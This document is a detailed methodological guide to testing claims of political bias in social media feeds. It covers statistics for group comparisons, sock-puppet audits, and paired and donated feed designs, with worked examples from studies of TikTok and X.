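The 95% confidence interval for the account-level effect on Israel and Palestine runs from −0.41 to 0.51, and on Trump from −0.34 to 0.49. Ibrahim and Girmay therefore rule out effects larger than about 0.5, but say that smaller ones remain possible. Those could still be substantial, since at an effect of 0.4, an account from the favoured side would beat one from the other side 70% of the time.

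They also fitted a model that predicted each video's views from its side, its age and its author's followers. If the model uses natural logarithms, pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as comparable anti-Trump videos (interval 0.9 to 6), and pro-Israel videos got about 1.6 times as many as comparable pro-Palestine videos (interval 0.5 to 5.4). Neither gap was statistically significant, and the p-value for Trump rose from 0.07 to 0.22 under a method better suited to a few dozen accounts. But the intervals are too wide to show that the two sides were treated equally.

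Statistical power is the probability that a test will find an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With this many accounts, the power to find an effect of 0.5 was 63% to 70%, so the test would miss it about one time in three. An auditor would need about 130 accounts on each side for 80% power to find an effect of 0.2, according to Noether's formula, a standard approximation for tests of this kind. Reading the same 25 accounts every minute instead of every hour would add almost no power. On ICE, the researchers had only six accounts on one side and five on the other, and they drew no conclusion.

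The one clear difference Ibrahim and Girmay found was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and saves per view, with effects of 0.51 and 0.64. This shows that the test could detect a large effect. They think the difference fits a more engaged audience better than a suppressed one, though they admit that it doesn't rule out suppression. But as with Knafo's videos, strangers usually react less often than followers, so a platform that stopped recommending an account to strangers would raise its reactions per view. And if a ranking system rewards reactions, the accounts that got more of them should have had more reach, other things being equal, and they did not.

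The study could also miss demotion of single posts, because an account's median stays the same if the platform reduces the reach of only its most popular posts. It would also miss a rule that reduced the reach of all videos about Israel and Palestine, whichever side they took, because it compared the sides only with each other. Test accounts that record what TikTok recommends can detect some of what public counters miss.

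So the study is stronger evidence that the usual proof of a shadow ban is unreliable than that TikTok did not suppress accounts. It also covers only a hand-picked set of prominent accounts, and small creators may fare differently.

Pseudoreplication can be much milder than this. Ibrahim and Girmay criticise Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai's 2025 comparison of 318 TikTok videos from the fighting of May 2021 for treating each video as independent. The average follower counts of the two sides differed roughly tenfold. But with one observation per video, the possible inflation is modest. If each author supplied two videos with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be only 1.5. Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai were also mainly studying how the two sides presented the war and which posts drew reactions. They found that pro-Palestinian videos drew more reactions, which agrees with the 2026 data.

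### Counting hashtags

The Network Contagion Research Institute, an American group that studies online threats, accused TikTok in *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) of promoting or muting topics to suit the Chinese government. TikTok was then fully owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The institute counted the posts carrying each of 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Instagram had about 2 billion users and TikTok about 1.5 billion, so the institute expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post.

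| Topic of the hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | about 2 |
| Pro-Palestinian | about 1.3 |
| Pro-Israel | 6.2 |
| Pro-Ukrainian | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |

The institute concluded that there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok amplified or suppressed content according to Beijing's interests.

Paul Matzko replied for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the totals went back to each platform's launch. Instagram started in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so any topic that people discussed mostly before 2017 will look rare on TikTok. He cited peaks in American searches for Tibet in April 2008 and December 2016, but only the second supports his argument, because Instagram did not exist in 2008. He also noted that TikTok's users are younger, and that people who were students during the Tibetan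 protests of 2008 are more likely to post about Tibet than people who were infants then.

These objections explain the results for Tibet better than those for Ukraine. Both platforms were well established when Russia launched its full invasion in 2022, so their ages can't explain much of Ukraine's ratio of 8.5, though differences between their users might. India, where many Tibetan exiles live, banned TikTok in 2020, and the institute didn't adjust its totals for where each app is available.

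A more basic problem is that the institute counted posts, and users decide what to post. A platform could have few Tibet videos and show them widely, or have many and show them to nobody. Removals, or creators' fear of being hidden, might reduce the number of posts, but researchers can't distinguish those causes from a lack of interest using the totals alone. The comparison also has only one platform on each side, and counting more hashtags or posts doesn't change that.

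The institute should have doubted its counter when it found more than 225 million TikTok posts with a hashtag supporting Kashmir, nearly ten times as many as for all its other political hashtags combined. Instead, it took the number as a sign of activity that TikTok must have known about. A counting error or automated posting is at least as plausible.

Matzko suggested counting posts on both platforms over the same period. This would remove the effect of the platforms' different ages, but it would still measure how much people posted, not how many people saw the posts. The institute had copied its method from TikTok, which in November 2023 used hashtag counts as equally weak evidence against accusations that it was biased against Israel.

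### Averages and medians

In *Updating our Israel/Gaza analysis 2 Years On*, Radway and Edelson (2025) compared views of TikTok videos with pro-Israel or pro-Palestinian hashtags. They used TikTok's data service for researchers to collect videos from 2 to 10 September 2025, and found about 17 pro-Palestinian videos for every pro-Israel one. The pro-Palestinian videos averaged about 11,500 views and the pro-Israel ones about 2,400, but the median was higher for pro-Israel videos, at 565 views compared with 472.

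Multiplying the gap in numbers by the gap in averages (17 × 4.8) gives the pro-Palestinian side about 80 times as many views in total. Both this ratio and the medians (472 and 565) are compatible with neutral ranking, though people could cite the ratio as evidence that TikTok favours Palestinians and the medians as evidence of the opposite. Most of the ratio reflects how many people posted, and a few hugely popular videos account for much of the rest. The medians are close, and since they count each video equally, a few prolific posters may have shifted them.

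JNS's *TikTok amplified pro-Hamas content during Israel-Gaza war* (2025) reported the 17-to-1 ratio as evidence of amplification. The ratio describes posting, and the researchers offered an explanation unrelated to ranking, which is that TikTok's users are young and polls show that younger Americans have become more critical of Israel. Hashtags are also a rough guide to an author's side. Only eight of the twenty most popular "pro-Israel" videos referred to support for Israel, and two were anti-Zionist.

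### Scores from a chatbot

In 2025, Schneider renewed an accusation against X that his organisation, the conservative Media Research Center, had made a year earlier. According to The Western Journal's *Alarming Report*, the centre's researchers ran eight tests on 1 and 2 July 2024 using Grok, X's chatbot, to see how X treated members of Congress. They reported that X amplified left-wing members and throttled conservative ones.

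MRC Free Speech America, the centre's project on online speech, presented scores in four categories as evidence: "mass appeal" (weighted at 38%), reputation (30%), toxicity (21%) and followers (11%). J.D. Vance, then a senator, got an overall score of 58.125. According to Grok's reply to the researchers, X would not recommend an account with a reputation score below 65, and Vance had 50. Democrats got better scores on average in all four categories.

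None of these scores measures reach. A chatbot asked for a score will usually supply one, even if it cannot look up the number that X uses. Simple checks would be to ask for the same senator's score on different days, to ask about an invented senator, and to compare the scores with actual view counts. NewsBusters (2024) also wrote that X employees had assigned favourable ratings to every left-leaning media outlet in a similar study, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what employees did.

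Graham and Andrejevic found that Republican accounts on X gained more views than Democratic ones after July 2024. They also cite a Washington Post analysis in which Republicans' posts received billions more views than Democrats'. A copy of that analysis, Reader Supported News' *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, notes that the shift could reflect the political views of the users who stayed, since many left-wing users had left. The view counts therefore contradict the claim that Democrats got more reach, but they don't show that X's ranking favoured Republicans.

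A better test of Schneider's claim would calculate one figure for each member of Congress, such as median views per post over the same months, and compare members with similar follower counts and posting habits. Congress has 535 voting members, enough to detect fairly small differences between the parties.

### TikTok after its change of owner

On 22 January 2026 a joint venture with majority American ownership took over TikTok's American business. Its investors include the computing company Oracle, whose founder Larry Ellison is an ally of Trump. Within days users complained that TikTok was holding back videos about ICE raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. The Deep Dive (2026) describes posts claiming that the Democratic Party's videos had fallen from millions of views each to zero. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, accused TikTok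 of suppressing criticism of Trump and opened a review on 26 January, according to Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026).

TikTok blamed a power cut. Caixin Global's *TikTok Outage Puts New U.S. Operations to the Test* (2026) reported that a severe winter storm had knocked out power at an Oracle data centre, causing what the joint venture called "a cascading systems failure". The Free Speech Center published the company's further explanation that creators might temporarily see zero views on videos that people had watched.

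An outage should affect videos about recipes and sport as much as those about politics, starting when the power failed and ending when engineers restored the service. Political suppression should affect one kind of content and continue after that. The American libertarian magazine Reason (2026) noted that several National Football League videos had also reportedly shown zero views, as had one by someone complaining of being ill. The league's view counts later returned to normal, as did those of a political commentator who had alleged censorship.

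Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven other academics ran a fuller test in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They followed more than 100,000 videos through January, grouped by political keywords, such as "ice", "alex pretti", "trump" and "epstein", and non-political ones, such as "recipe" and "oscar". New posts in every group fell almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the outage, three days after TikTok changed owner. Mentions of ICE, Pretti and Renee Good, whom an ICE agent had killed, recovered within about 24 hours. Total views also fell in both the political and non-political groups, then began to rebound.

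This is strong evidence that the outage caused the general collapse, but much weaker evidence about subtler treatment. As the researchers acknowledge, posts for and against Trump share the same keywords. In a hypothetical case where critical posts draw 40% of the views under "trump" and TikTok cuts their reach by a quarter, total views under the keyword would fall by 10%. Nobody could pick out that drop in a chart of views recovering from near zero.

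The test also left out private messages, where some users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein". Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts* reported that Newsom's office had tried sending such a message itself and said it had independently confirmed cases of suppression. An outage might explain failed messages, but it would be a poor explanation if only messages with that word failed while others sent at the same moment got through. Sending both kinds repeatedly from several accounts would test this.

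A TikTok spokeswoman denied any change to the algorithm since the takeover. Guinaudeau said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) that "we can't verify it", although a massive change, such as the disappearance of all political content, would be visible. The new owners plan to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, so data from January can't show how it behaves in later months. Ibrahim and Girmay found no large gap between pro-Trump and anti-Trump accounts in April, after the takeover, but they have no readings from before January to show whether the gap has changed.

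### A checklist for group comparisons

1. Write down the accounts, the side each one is on, the measure and the dates before looking at any view counts.
2. Confirm that the measure is reach. Counts of posts, hashtags and chatbot scores are not.
3. Give each account one number, and state how many accounts are on each side. If the accusation concerns single posts, compare posts, but use a method that allows for several posts by one author.
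4. Report the design effect whenever the data contain repeated readings.
5. Shuffle the labels a few thousand times. If the test finds a gap in many more than 5% of the shuffles, discard it.
6. Compare the sides on followers, age of posts, language and country, and repeat the test on accounts or posts that are alike in these respects.
7. Include unrelated topics, so that an outage or a slow week shows up in them as well.
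8. Publish the confidence interval and the smallest effect the test could reliably have found, along with every version of the analysis that was run.

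## Using test accounts to see what a feed recommends

An auditor can study what a feed recommends by opening test accounts, which researchers often call sock puppets, and recording every post the platform shows them. The auditor decides whom each account follows and what it watches, so a post by an author the account does not follow has usually come from the platform's recommendations. A view count cannot show what the feed alone contributes, because it also includes views from search and links.

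### Running the test

1. Before creating any accounts, write down which authors the accusation concerns and which side each is on.
2. Create at least four accounts for each kind of user, such as left-leaning, right-leaning and politically balanced users, plus a group that follows nobody.
3. Open the ranked feed on a fixed schedule and save each post with its author, position and time. Mark advertisements and posts from followed accounts.
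4. Collect everything the listed authors published in the same period, including posts that never appeared in a test feed.
5. Count how often each author appeared to each test account, and compare the count with a baseline.
6. Reduce each test account to one figure before comparing groups of accounts.

The simplest baseline is how much each author published:

exposure ratio = author's share of appearances ÷ author's share of posts

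If Senator Smith wrote 5% of the politicians' posts in a month and 15% of those in the test feeds, her exposure ratio is 3.

Some auditors also give less weight to posts further down the feed. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, gave the first post in a 500-post feed a weight of about 1, the 100th about 0.3 and the 300th about 0.03. They chose this curve so that the top fifth of the feed would get 70% of the attention. The 70% comes from research on how unevenly views spread across one account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, not on how attention fades along a feed. The weights are therefore a rough guess, and an auditor who uses them should also publish the unweighted counts.

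Each group needs at least four accounts because a complete separation between smaller groups can too easily arise by chance. Suppose three left-leaning and three right-leaning accounts record how many far-right posts they see, and every right-leaning account sees more than any left-leaning one. Six accounts can split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those separate the high counts from the low ones completely, one in each direction. Chance alone would therefore produce such a result one time in ten. With four accounts in each group, it would do so 2 times in 70, or about 3%. Saving more posts per account does not change these odds, for the same reason that hourly readings of one video add few independent observations.

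Adding test accounts helps only if they differ, because accounts with the same follow list and habits see nearly the same feed. Morosini and colleagues assigned each of 14 written personalities to 80 accounts, so they based their margins of error on the 14 personalities rather than the 1,120 accounts. The number of authors in the feeds matters too, because a thousand test accounts that all see the same three right-wing commentators provide little evidence about right-wing authors in general.

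### Choices that change the result

Whom a test account follows can affect its feed more than the algorithm does. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) ran 20 accounts on Twitter around the 2022 US midterm elections, though Twitter's restrictions left them with usable data from 18. Each account began by following one Senate candidate. Twice a day it followed six more people, either users its existing contacts had retweeted or users Twitter suggested. The politics of the resulting network was the best predictor of the politics in the feed. The algorithm added a small shift to the right for every group. An auditor who draws up the follow lists by hand therefore decides much of the result.

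Many researchers use passive accounts, which follow people but never like or reply. Ye and colleagues did this because reactions start a feedback loop, in which the feed adapts to the account and the account then reacts to the adapted feed. Duskin and colleagues also thought it wrong to risk spreading false election rumours. They point out that the less active three quarters of Twitter users publish a median of zero posts a month, so a silent account is not unusual. But silent people still click on some posts and linger on others, and a passive account gives the platform none of these signals. On TikTok, even watching a video is a signal, so an auditor who watches every political video and skips the rest trains the feed to show more politics.

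Profile details such as location, age and gender can also affect what a feed recommends. Reporters at P3 Nyheter, a Swedish radio news programme, scrolled TikTok and Instagram for months as eight invented young voters in three parts of Sweden. According to Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), their male profiles saw far more political content than the female ones. Morosini and colleagues found no such average effect on X. They tested 18 average effects of age, gender and location. Two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for multiple tests. When they looked at each personality separately, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they pointed in different directions. Profile details seem to change what some users see, but an auditor can't predict how, so the safest course is to keep them the same across groups or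 assign them at random.

Software can run hundreds of accounts on an exact schedule, but platforms try to detect and suspend automated accounts. People scrolling by hand are harder to detect, but they manage far fewer accounts and behave less consistently. Suspensions can distort the results if they affect one group of accounts more than another, so the auditor should report how many accounts each group lost.

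### Recommendations on X around the 2024 election

Ye and colleagues ran 120 accounts on X from 2 October to 19 November 2024, starting a month before the American presidential election and ending two weeks after it. One group of 30 followed nobody. Another 30 followed ten left-leaning news outlets and four Democratic accounts, including Kamala Harris's, and 30 more followed the Republican equivalents. The last 30 followed moderate outlets from both sides and both presidential candidates. Software saved the For You feeds four times a day and collected 9.79 million posts.

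In every group, a few authors got much of the exposure. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all authors get equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single author gets everything. If three authors appear once each and a fourth appears seven times, the coefficient is 0.45. The study's average was higher, and the accounts that followed Republicans had the most concentrated feeds.

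The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommended before it had information about a user's politics. Among the 20 authors shown to them most, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%. Among the top 100, the gap was smaller, at 31% and 21%. Ye and colleagues did not adjust for how much each author posted, so a few right-wing commentators who post very often could account for part of the gap.

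To study the partisan accounts, the researchers needed a baseline for out-of-network posts, which never appear in a chronological feed of followed accounts. They used the feeds of the balanced accounts:

change in exposure = (exposure in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (exposure in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

Exposure is the weighted number of appearances per 1,000 posts. Adding 1 avoids division by zero and prevents enormous ratios for authors who rarely appear, but it also understates gains. An author who goes from 1 to 3 appearances has gained 200%, but the formula gives 100%. By this measure, the left-leaning accounts saw more of left-wing authors and less of right-wing ones, and the right-leaning accounts saw the reverse. The average gain was slightly larger on the left (37%) than on the right (30%). Musk was among the authors whose exposure fell most in left-leaning feeds.

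Morosini and colleagues reached a different result on the same platform. They ran test accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, using GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to choose whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. They then compared each account's For You feed with its chronological Following feed.

| Type of post | Share of the Following feed | Change in For You | 95% confidence interval |
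|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23% | +16% to +32% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6% | −15% to +2% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32% | +24% to +42% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39% | +14% to +70% |

About 18 of every 100 posts in the For You feed were right-leaning, compared with 15 in the Following feed. The increase was similar for left-leaning users (22%) and right-leaning users (25%). Left-leaning posts were 17% less common in For You than in Following for right-leaning users, but did not change significantly for left-leaning users.

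The studies' different baselines can explain much of the difference between their results. If X shows everyone slightly more right-wing content, the balanced accounts see more of it too, so comparing other accounts with them cancels out the effect. Comparing with a chronological feed reveals the effect because that feed lacks the general lean. The two results are compatible if X personalised its recommendations towards each user's side and also leaned to the right for everyone.

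The Following feed depended partly on X, because each agent chose whom to follow from a page of accounts that X suggested. Any favouritism in those suggestions would enter the baseline and hide part of the effect. Trump had also just won the election, which may have given right-wing authors more to post about and their readers more to react to. Morosini and colleagues note that For You also draws on a larger pool of posts, so their figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

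### Comparing appearances with posts

Sky News, the British broadcaster, ran a test on X in 2025 that counted both appearances and posts. Morris reports in *Welcome to Fakerfield* that the test used nine new accounts, three each with left-wing, right-wing and neutral profiles. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Sky worked with academics and trained a language model for the project. According to GIJN, users of all political leanings saw more right-wing posts than left-wing or neutral ones.

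Sky also compared 33 politicians. Rupert Lowe, a right-wing member of Parliament whose party Musk later endorsed, wrote 6% of their posts and received 24% of the exposure, an exposure ratio of 4. George Galloway, a left-wing former member, posted the most. He wrote 13% of the posts and received 3% of the exposure, a ratio of about 0.23, according to Selby for Europe (2025), a British blog. Galloway had many more followers than Lowe, and their posts drew similar levels of reaction.

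The comparison shows that Lowe did not appear more often because he posted more, had more followers or got far more reactions. X lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, which would reduce Galloway's exposure per post, but this could hardly explain why he got an eighth of Lowe's total exposure while posting twice as often. Other explanations remain possible. If many of Galloway's readers live outside Britain, for example, X might reasonably predict that new British users would ignore him. Attention from Musk may also explain the gap, since it was strongly associated with exposure in Efstratiou and colleagues' data. Prospect, a British magazine, reports speculation that Musk adjusted the algorithm to favour Lowe, but Sky's figures are not enough to distinguish that from the effect of Musk's own replies and reposts.

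Grabowicz, of University College Dublin, and four colleagues made a similar comparison for whole parties before the German election of February 2025. Two accounts followed the same 64 German politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties. From 3 to 31 January, software saved the first 35 posts in their feeds every half hour. The researchers also collected the posts of 436 politicians.

| Party | Share of politicians' posts | Share of their For You appearances | Exposure ratio |
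|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (left-wing populist) | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| AfD (far right) | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
| CDU (centre right) | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.1 |

The AfD had by far the largest share of the appearances, but the BSW gained most relative to what it posted. Some of the BSW's lead on that measure comes from which accounts the test accounts followed. They followed about half of the BSW accounts in the data (seven of 13) but only about a tenth of the Green ones, and posts from followed accounts appeared more often. Following does not explain the gap between the AfD and the SPD, because the test accounts followed about an eighth of each party's accounts.

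Reactions are a better explanation for that gap, since posts by AfD members drew more likes and reposts on average. Grabowicz's team ran a regression on how often each post appeared, holding likes, replies, views and following constant. The AfD still gained about 1.1 extra appearances per post for each user, and the BSW about 4. But the model explained only 7% of the variation between posts, and a version without the parties explained 6%. The model therefore left out most of what determines whether a post appears, including the post's text and pictures and the platform's estimate of the viewer's interests. Any of these could differ between parties.

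The two feeds were also nearly identical. They show in great detail what one kind of user, someone who follows equal numbers of politicians from every party, saw over four weeks. Few Germans do that, so the test doesn't measure what the average voter sees.

### TikTok during the 2024 campaign

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran a much larger test. Each week from 30 April 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones, with their locations falsely set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first played up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, for a minute each. After a day's pause, the accounts spent six days playing the videos recommended in the For You feed, ten an hour, for up to ten seconds each. Three accounts a week, all with locations set to Georgia, did not play the partisan videos.

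The researchers wiped every phone before each run. They attempted 567 runs and kept 323. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's own article on Springer Nature Communities, describes suspended accounts and a stretch in summer when the Texas phones lost their connection and nobody was available to repair it. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and compared equal numbers of videos from each.

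About a quarter of the more than 280,000 recommendations had English transcripts, which three language models classified. The accounts trained on Republican videos got about 11.5% more content supporting their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking Democrats. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos that Democratic accounts saw, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those that Republican accounts saw. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

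The team then tested whether popularity could explain the imbalance. They built 48 simulated feeds that chose videos using public metrics such as likes, comments, plays and followers, and none came close to the Republican lean that TikTok produced. This is better evidence than a comparison of raw counts. But TikTok also has private signals, such as how long people watch, and videos attacking Democrats may have held viewers' attention longer than the videos' likes suggest.

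The training videos are another weakness. The researchers matched the channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office holders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may have treated someone who watches official channels as interested in politics in general, and someone who watches partisan creators as interested in one side. Every Democratic test account watched videos from the same few channels, so more runs would not remove this difference. Repeating the test with a second set of channels for each party would show how much it matters.

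### Why posting frequency has to come first

A French test shows why a count of posts is needed. People vs Big Tech set up six accounts on X and six on TikTok for *X and TikTok algorithms favour the far right* (2026). On each platform, three accounts followed parties and politicians of the left, and three followed those of the centre, right and far right. Testers scrolled each feed for ten minutes a day from 23 to 27 February 2026, shortly before the municipal elections, and paused on political posts.

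On X, 59% of the official political posts shown to the right-leaning test accounts came from far-right politicians and parties, and 6% came from the radical left. For the left-leaning accounts, 54% came from the radical left and 20% from the far right.

The follow lists account for part of the 59%, since two of the six parties that the right-leaning accounts followed were on the far right. If every party had posted equally, a feed that favoured nobody would have taken about a third of its posts from followed parties from those two. The 20% is the group's strongest result because follow lists are less able to explain it, as the left-leaning accounts followed no far-right parties. But the test took place during an intense public debate about the death of a far-right activist, Quentin Deranque, and the group warned that this may have affected what the accounts saw.

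The group also ranked politicians by how often they appeared. President Emmanuel Macron had 10.3 million followers on X, more than any other French political account, yet came 28th. The group took this as proof that follower numbers could not explain its results. It is right about followers, but the ranking counts appearances and takes no account of how often each politician posted. These invented figures for five days show why that matters:

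| | Posts | Appearances | Place by appearances | Appearances per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-right deputy | 200 | 40 | 1st | 0.2 |
| Mayoral candidate | 60 | 18 | 2nd | 0.3 |
| President | 10 | 6 | 3rd | 0.6 |

The president's posts appeared the fewest times in total, although each one was three times as likely to appear as one of the deputy's. A reader who couldn't see the first column would conclude that the platform was suppressing his posts.

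Appearances per post can mislead too. X lowers the scores of repeated authors, so someone who posts 40 times a day should expect fewer appearances per post than someone who posts twice a day, even if the platform favours neither. The fairest comparison is between authors who post about equally often.

Macron's ranking is also based on very few posts. X showed the six test accounts 630 official political posts by 112 politicians and parties. Of these, 27 or more appeared at least as often as Macron, and the rest appeared at least once, so he can have appeared at most 19 times in 30 sessions. Two or three more appearances could have moved him up several places.

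Counting posts would not have required the platforms' help, because politicians' posts are public. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, counted them in a similar test of parties on TikTok and X. Its *Democracy in the feed* (2025) reports that the AfD was the most visible party on X even though the parties uploaded similar amounts. The German edition, *Demokratie im Feed* (2025), reports that the Greens supplied 16.8% of the uploads but 6.3% of the feed appearances.

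The foundation's TikTok figures also show why an auditor should count different videos and total appearances separately. TikTok showed the test profiles more different videos from the Left party (312) than from the AfD (229). But the AfD's videos appeared more often, 3,181 times in total compared with 2,295 for the Left's. That is about 14 appearances per AfD video and 7 per Left video.

### Are new accounts typical?

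X did not answer People vs Big Tech's questions about the French test. TikTok objected that the test used few accounts, covered a short period and included few political posts. It also objected that the test did not follow the official classification of parties and that new accounts do not reflect how people typically experience the platform. People vs Big Tech replied that, without access to the platforms' data, researchers and journalists can audit the algorithms only by creating accounts.

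The objection about size is sound, especially for TikTok, where the six accounts saw only 112 official political posts in five days. If the right-leaning accounts saw half of them, the finding that 56% of the posts shown to those accounts came from the far right is based on about 31 posts. The objection about classification is weaker. The interior ministry had recently labelled the left-wing party La France Insoumise "extreme left", while the group kept it under "radical left", but a different label would not change how often the party appeared.

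The objection about new accounts applies to nearly every study of this kind. A platform with little data on a user has to rely on general popularity, location and whatever the user has just done, so its recommendations can change quickly. In the American TikTok test, political content rose sharply after the training videos and then declined, though it stayed above the level for untrained accounts. The test's 323 runs address the objection about sample size, but each account lasted only a week, so the accounts were still new. Morosini and colleagues also warn that X may weigh a new account's profile details differently from an established one's.

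These tests cannot show whether a tilt would strengthen or weaken as an account aged. A user who has liked cookery and football posts for years may see little politics, while one who has argued about immigration for years may see more far-right posts than any new account does. The results still describe real experiences, because everyone who joins a platform starts with a new account, and they show what a company recommends when it has little information about a user. But they are poor evidence of what the electorate as a whole sees.

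An auditor can partly meet the objection by keeping accounts running for months, as Duskin and colleagues did, and checking whether the tilt fades. This is not always possible. After seven days, X stopped showing a feed to those of Ye and colleagues' accounts that followed nobody. Around the election it stopped showing new ones a feed immediately, which left the researchers with about ten older accounts that followed nobody. Researchers can also recruit real users and record their paired feeds, so the group's reply that test accounts are the only method goes too far. Recruiting users costs more, but they have long histories and genuine tastes.

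### What a test with twelve accounts can establish

A small test can settle a narrow question if the effect is large. *Elon Musk's tweets about politics appear in X users' feeds* (Hays, 2024) describes such a test by the American magazine Fortune. Its journalists created 12 accounts on X with different interests, such as fashion, finance and sport. None followed Musk or reacted to his posts. For five days in late October 2024, the journalists opened each account for five minutes a day and scrolled past 60 to 100 posts.

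Musk's posts appeared in about 90% of the 60 sessions, and in two thirds of them one was among the first three posts. All 12 accounts had seen his posts within two sessions. If X showed them to fewer than 78% of accounts set up in this way, the chance that all 12 would see them would be under 5%. Twelve accounts are therefore enough to show that X routinely recommended its owner's posts to new users who had not asked for them, and placed them high in the feed. This supports the claim that reach differs between accounts, at least in that Musk appeared more than any other individual.

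This evidence also partly supports the claim that ranking caused the difference. Since the accounts did not follow Musk, the software that builds the feed must have added his posts. But Musk had about 203 million followers, and in the last weeks of a campaign he posted 20 times or more on some days. Any system that favours popular, frequent authors would show him often. To measure what X's ranking added beyond that, the journalists would have needed a baseline, such as the exposure ratios of other very popular people who post as much.

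Elon Musk's posts increased on nearly all the accounts during the week, including one that went from two in a session to 22. When his posts more than doubled on an account that had clicked "not interested in Elon Musk", that may simply have been part of the same rise. Giving the instruction to six accounts chosen at random and comparing them with the other six would have tested whether it had any effect.

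Fortune's test does not show that X singled Musk out. Studies with comparison accounts, such as Sky's with Galloway, and the simulated feeds in the American TikTok study come closer to showing this kind of treatment, because they check whether ordinary differences in posting or popularity could produce the same gap. But even these studies can match accounts only on publicly available numbers, while the platforms rank posts using private predictions about each viewer.

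A recording of a feed cannot show that someone at the platform decided to favour an account. Two former Twitter employees told Fortune that the feed would not show so many posts from one person on its own, and one thought a "manual override" was almost certain, but they based this on their knowledge of the system, not on the test. The TikTok researchers had far more data but could not tell whether the imbalance they found came from intentional design, the system's response to the available videos, or both.

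## Measuring what real users are shown

Most test accounts are new, but many of the people at the centre of an accusation have used the platform for years. Auditors can also record what the platform shows those people, using three methods that each hold more factors constant than the last.

| Design | What the auditor compares | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Donated feeds | What different volunteers saw | Nothing, though the volunteers have real histories and tastes |
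| Paired feeds | The ranked and chronological feeds of one user at one moment | The user, the accounts they follow, and what those accounts have just posted |
| Random assignment | Users put on a ranked feed and users put on a chronological one | On average, everything about the users, including traits nobody measured |

### Feeds donated by volunteers

In the simplest design, volunteers let researchers see what appeared on their screens. Most install a browser extension that records pages as they load. Europeans can also request their history from a platform under the GDPR and share it with the researchers.

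*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist* (2022) used data from 1,181 Americans who answered a survey and installed an extension that recorded their browsing. Of these, 778 came from a nationally representative sample, 97 had earlier expressed racial or gender resentment, and 306 used YouTube often. The last two groups added people who were more likely to watch alternative and extremist channels, but they distorted the totals, so the researchers weighted the answers.

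Suppose heavy YouTube users are 10% of the population but 40% of a sample. Weighting the sample to match the population gives each heavy user a weight of 0.25 and everyone else a weight of 1.5. If 30% of the heavy users and 2% of the others saw a certain channel, the estimated share of the population that saw it is 13.2% without weighting and 4.8% with it.

Weights correct only for traits that the researchers measured. Most people refuse to install a tracker, and those who agree may differ from them in ways that no survey asks about. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offered extra pay for running an extension on a desktop computer. Of the 6,043 X users who had completed the study's first survey, 784 (13%) ran the extension. A browser extension also misses whatever the volunteer sees in a phone app.

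Donated feeds show what real people saw, but they do not include a baseline. Suppose 100 volunteers follow Senator Smith and 100 follow Senator Jones, and over a week 20 of the first group and 60 of the second see a post by their senator. Ranking may have reduced Smith's reach, but she may also have posted less, or her followers may open the app less often. A chronological feed recorded at the same moment would show which of her posts were available to them.

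### Two feeds from the same person

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues recruited up to 150 Americans a day in February 2023, all of whom followed at least 50 accounts and opened Twitter several times a week. An extension copied the posts at the top of each person's ranked feed while an overlay kept the person from reading them. At the same time, the researchers requested the person's chronological feed through Twitter's API, the interface that let outside programs fetch data. They left out advertisements.

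The two feeds belong to the same person at the same moment, so neither the day's news nor the person's choice of accounts can explain a difference between them. Posting frequency is also less of a problem than it is with test accounts, because an author who posted forty times that day also fills more of the chronological feed, which is the baseline.

Comparing paired feeds does not fully separate the algorithm's effect from the user's preferences. Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers the more emotional posts from the few dozen accounts they follow, but has no setting to select them. A ranked feed with more emotional posts may be showing this person what they would have chosen. The researchers therefore showed participants the top ten posts from each feed in random order and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

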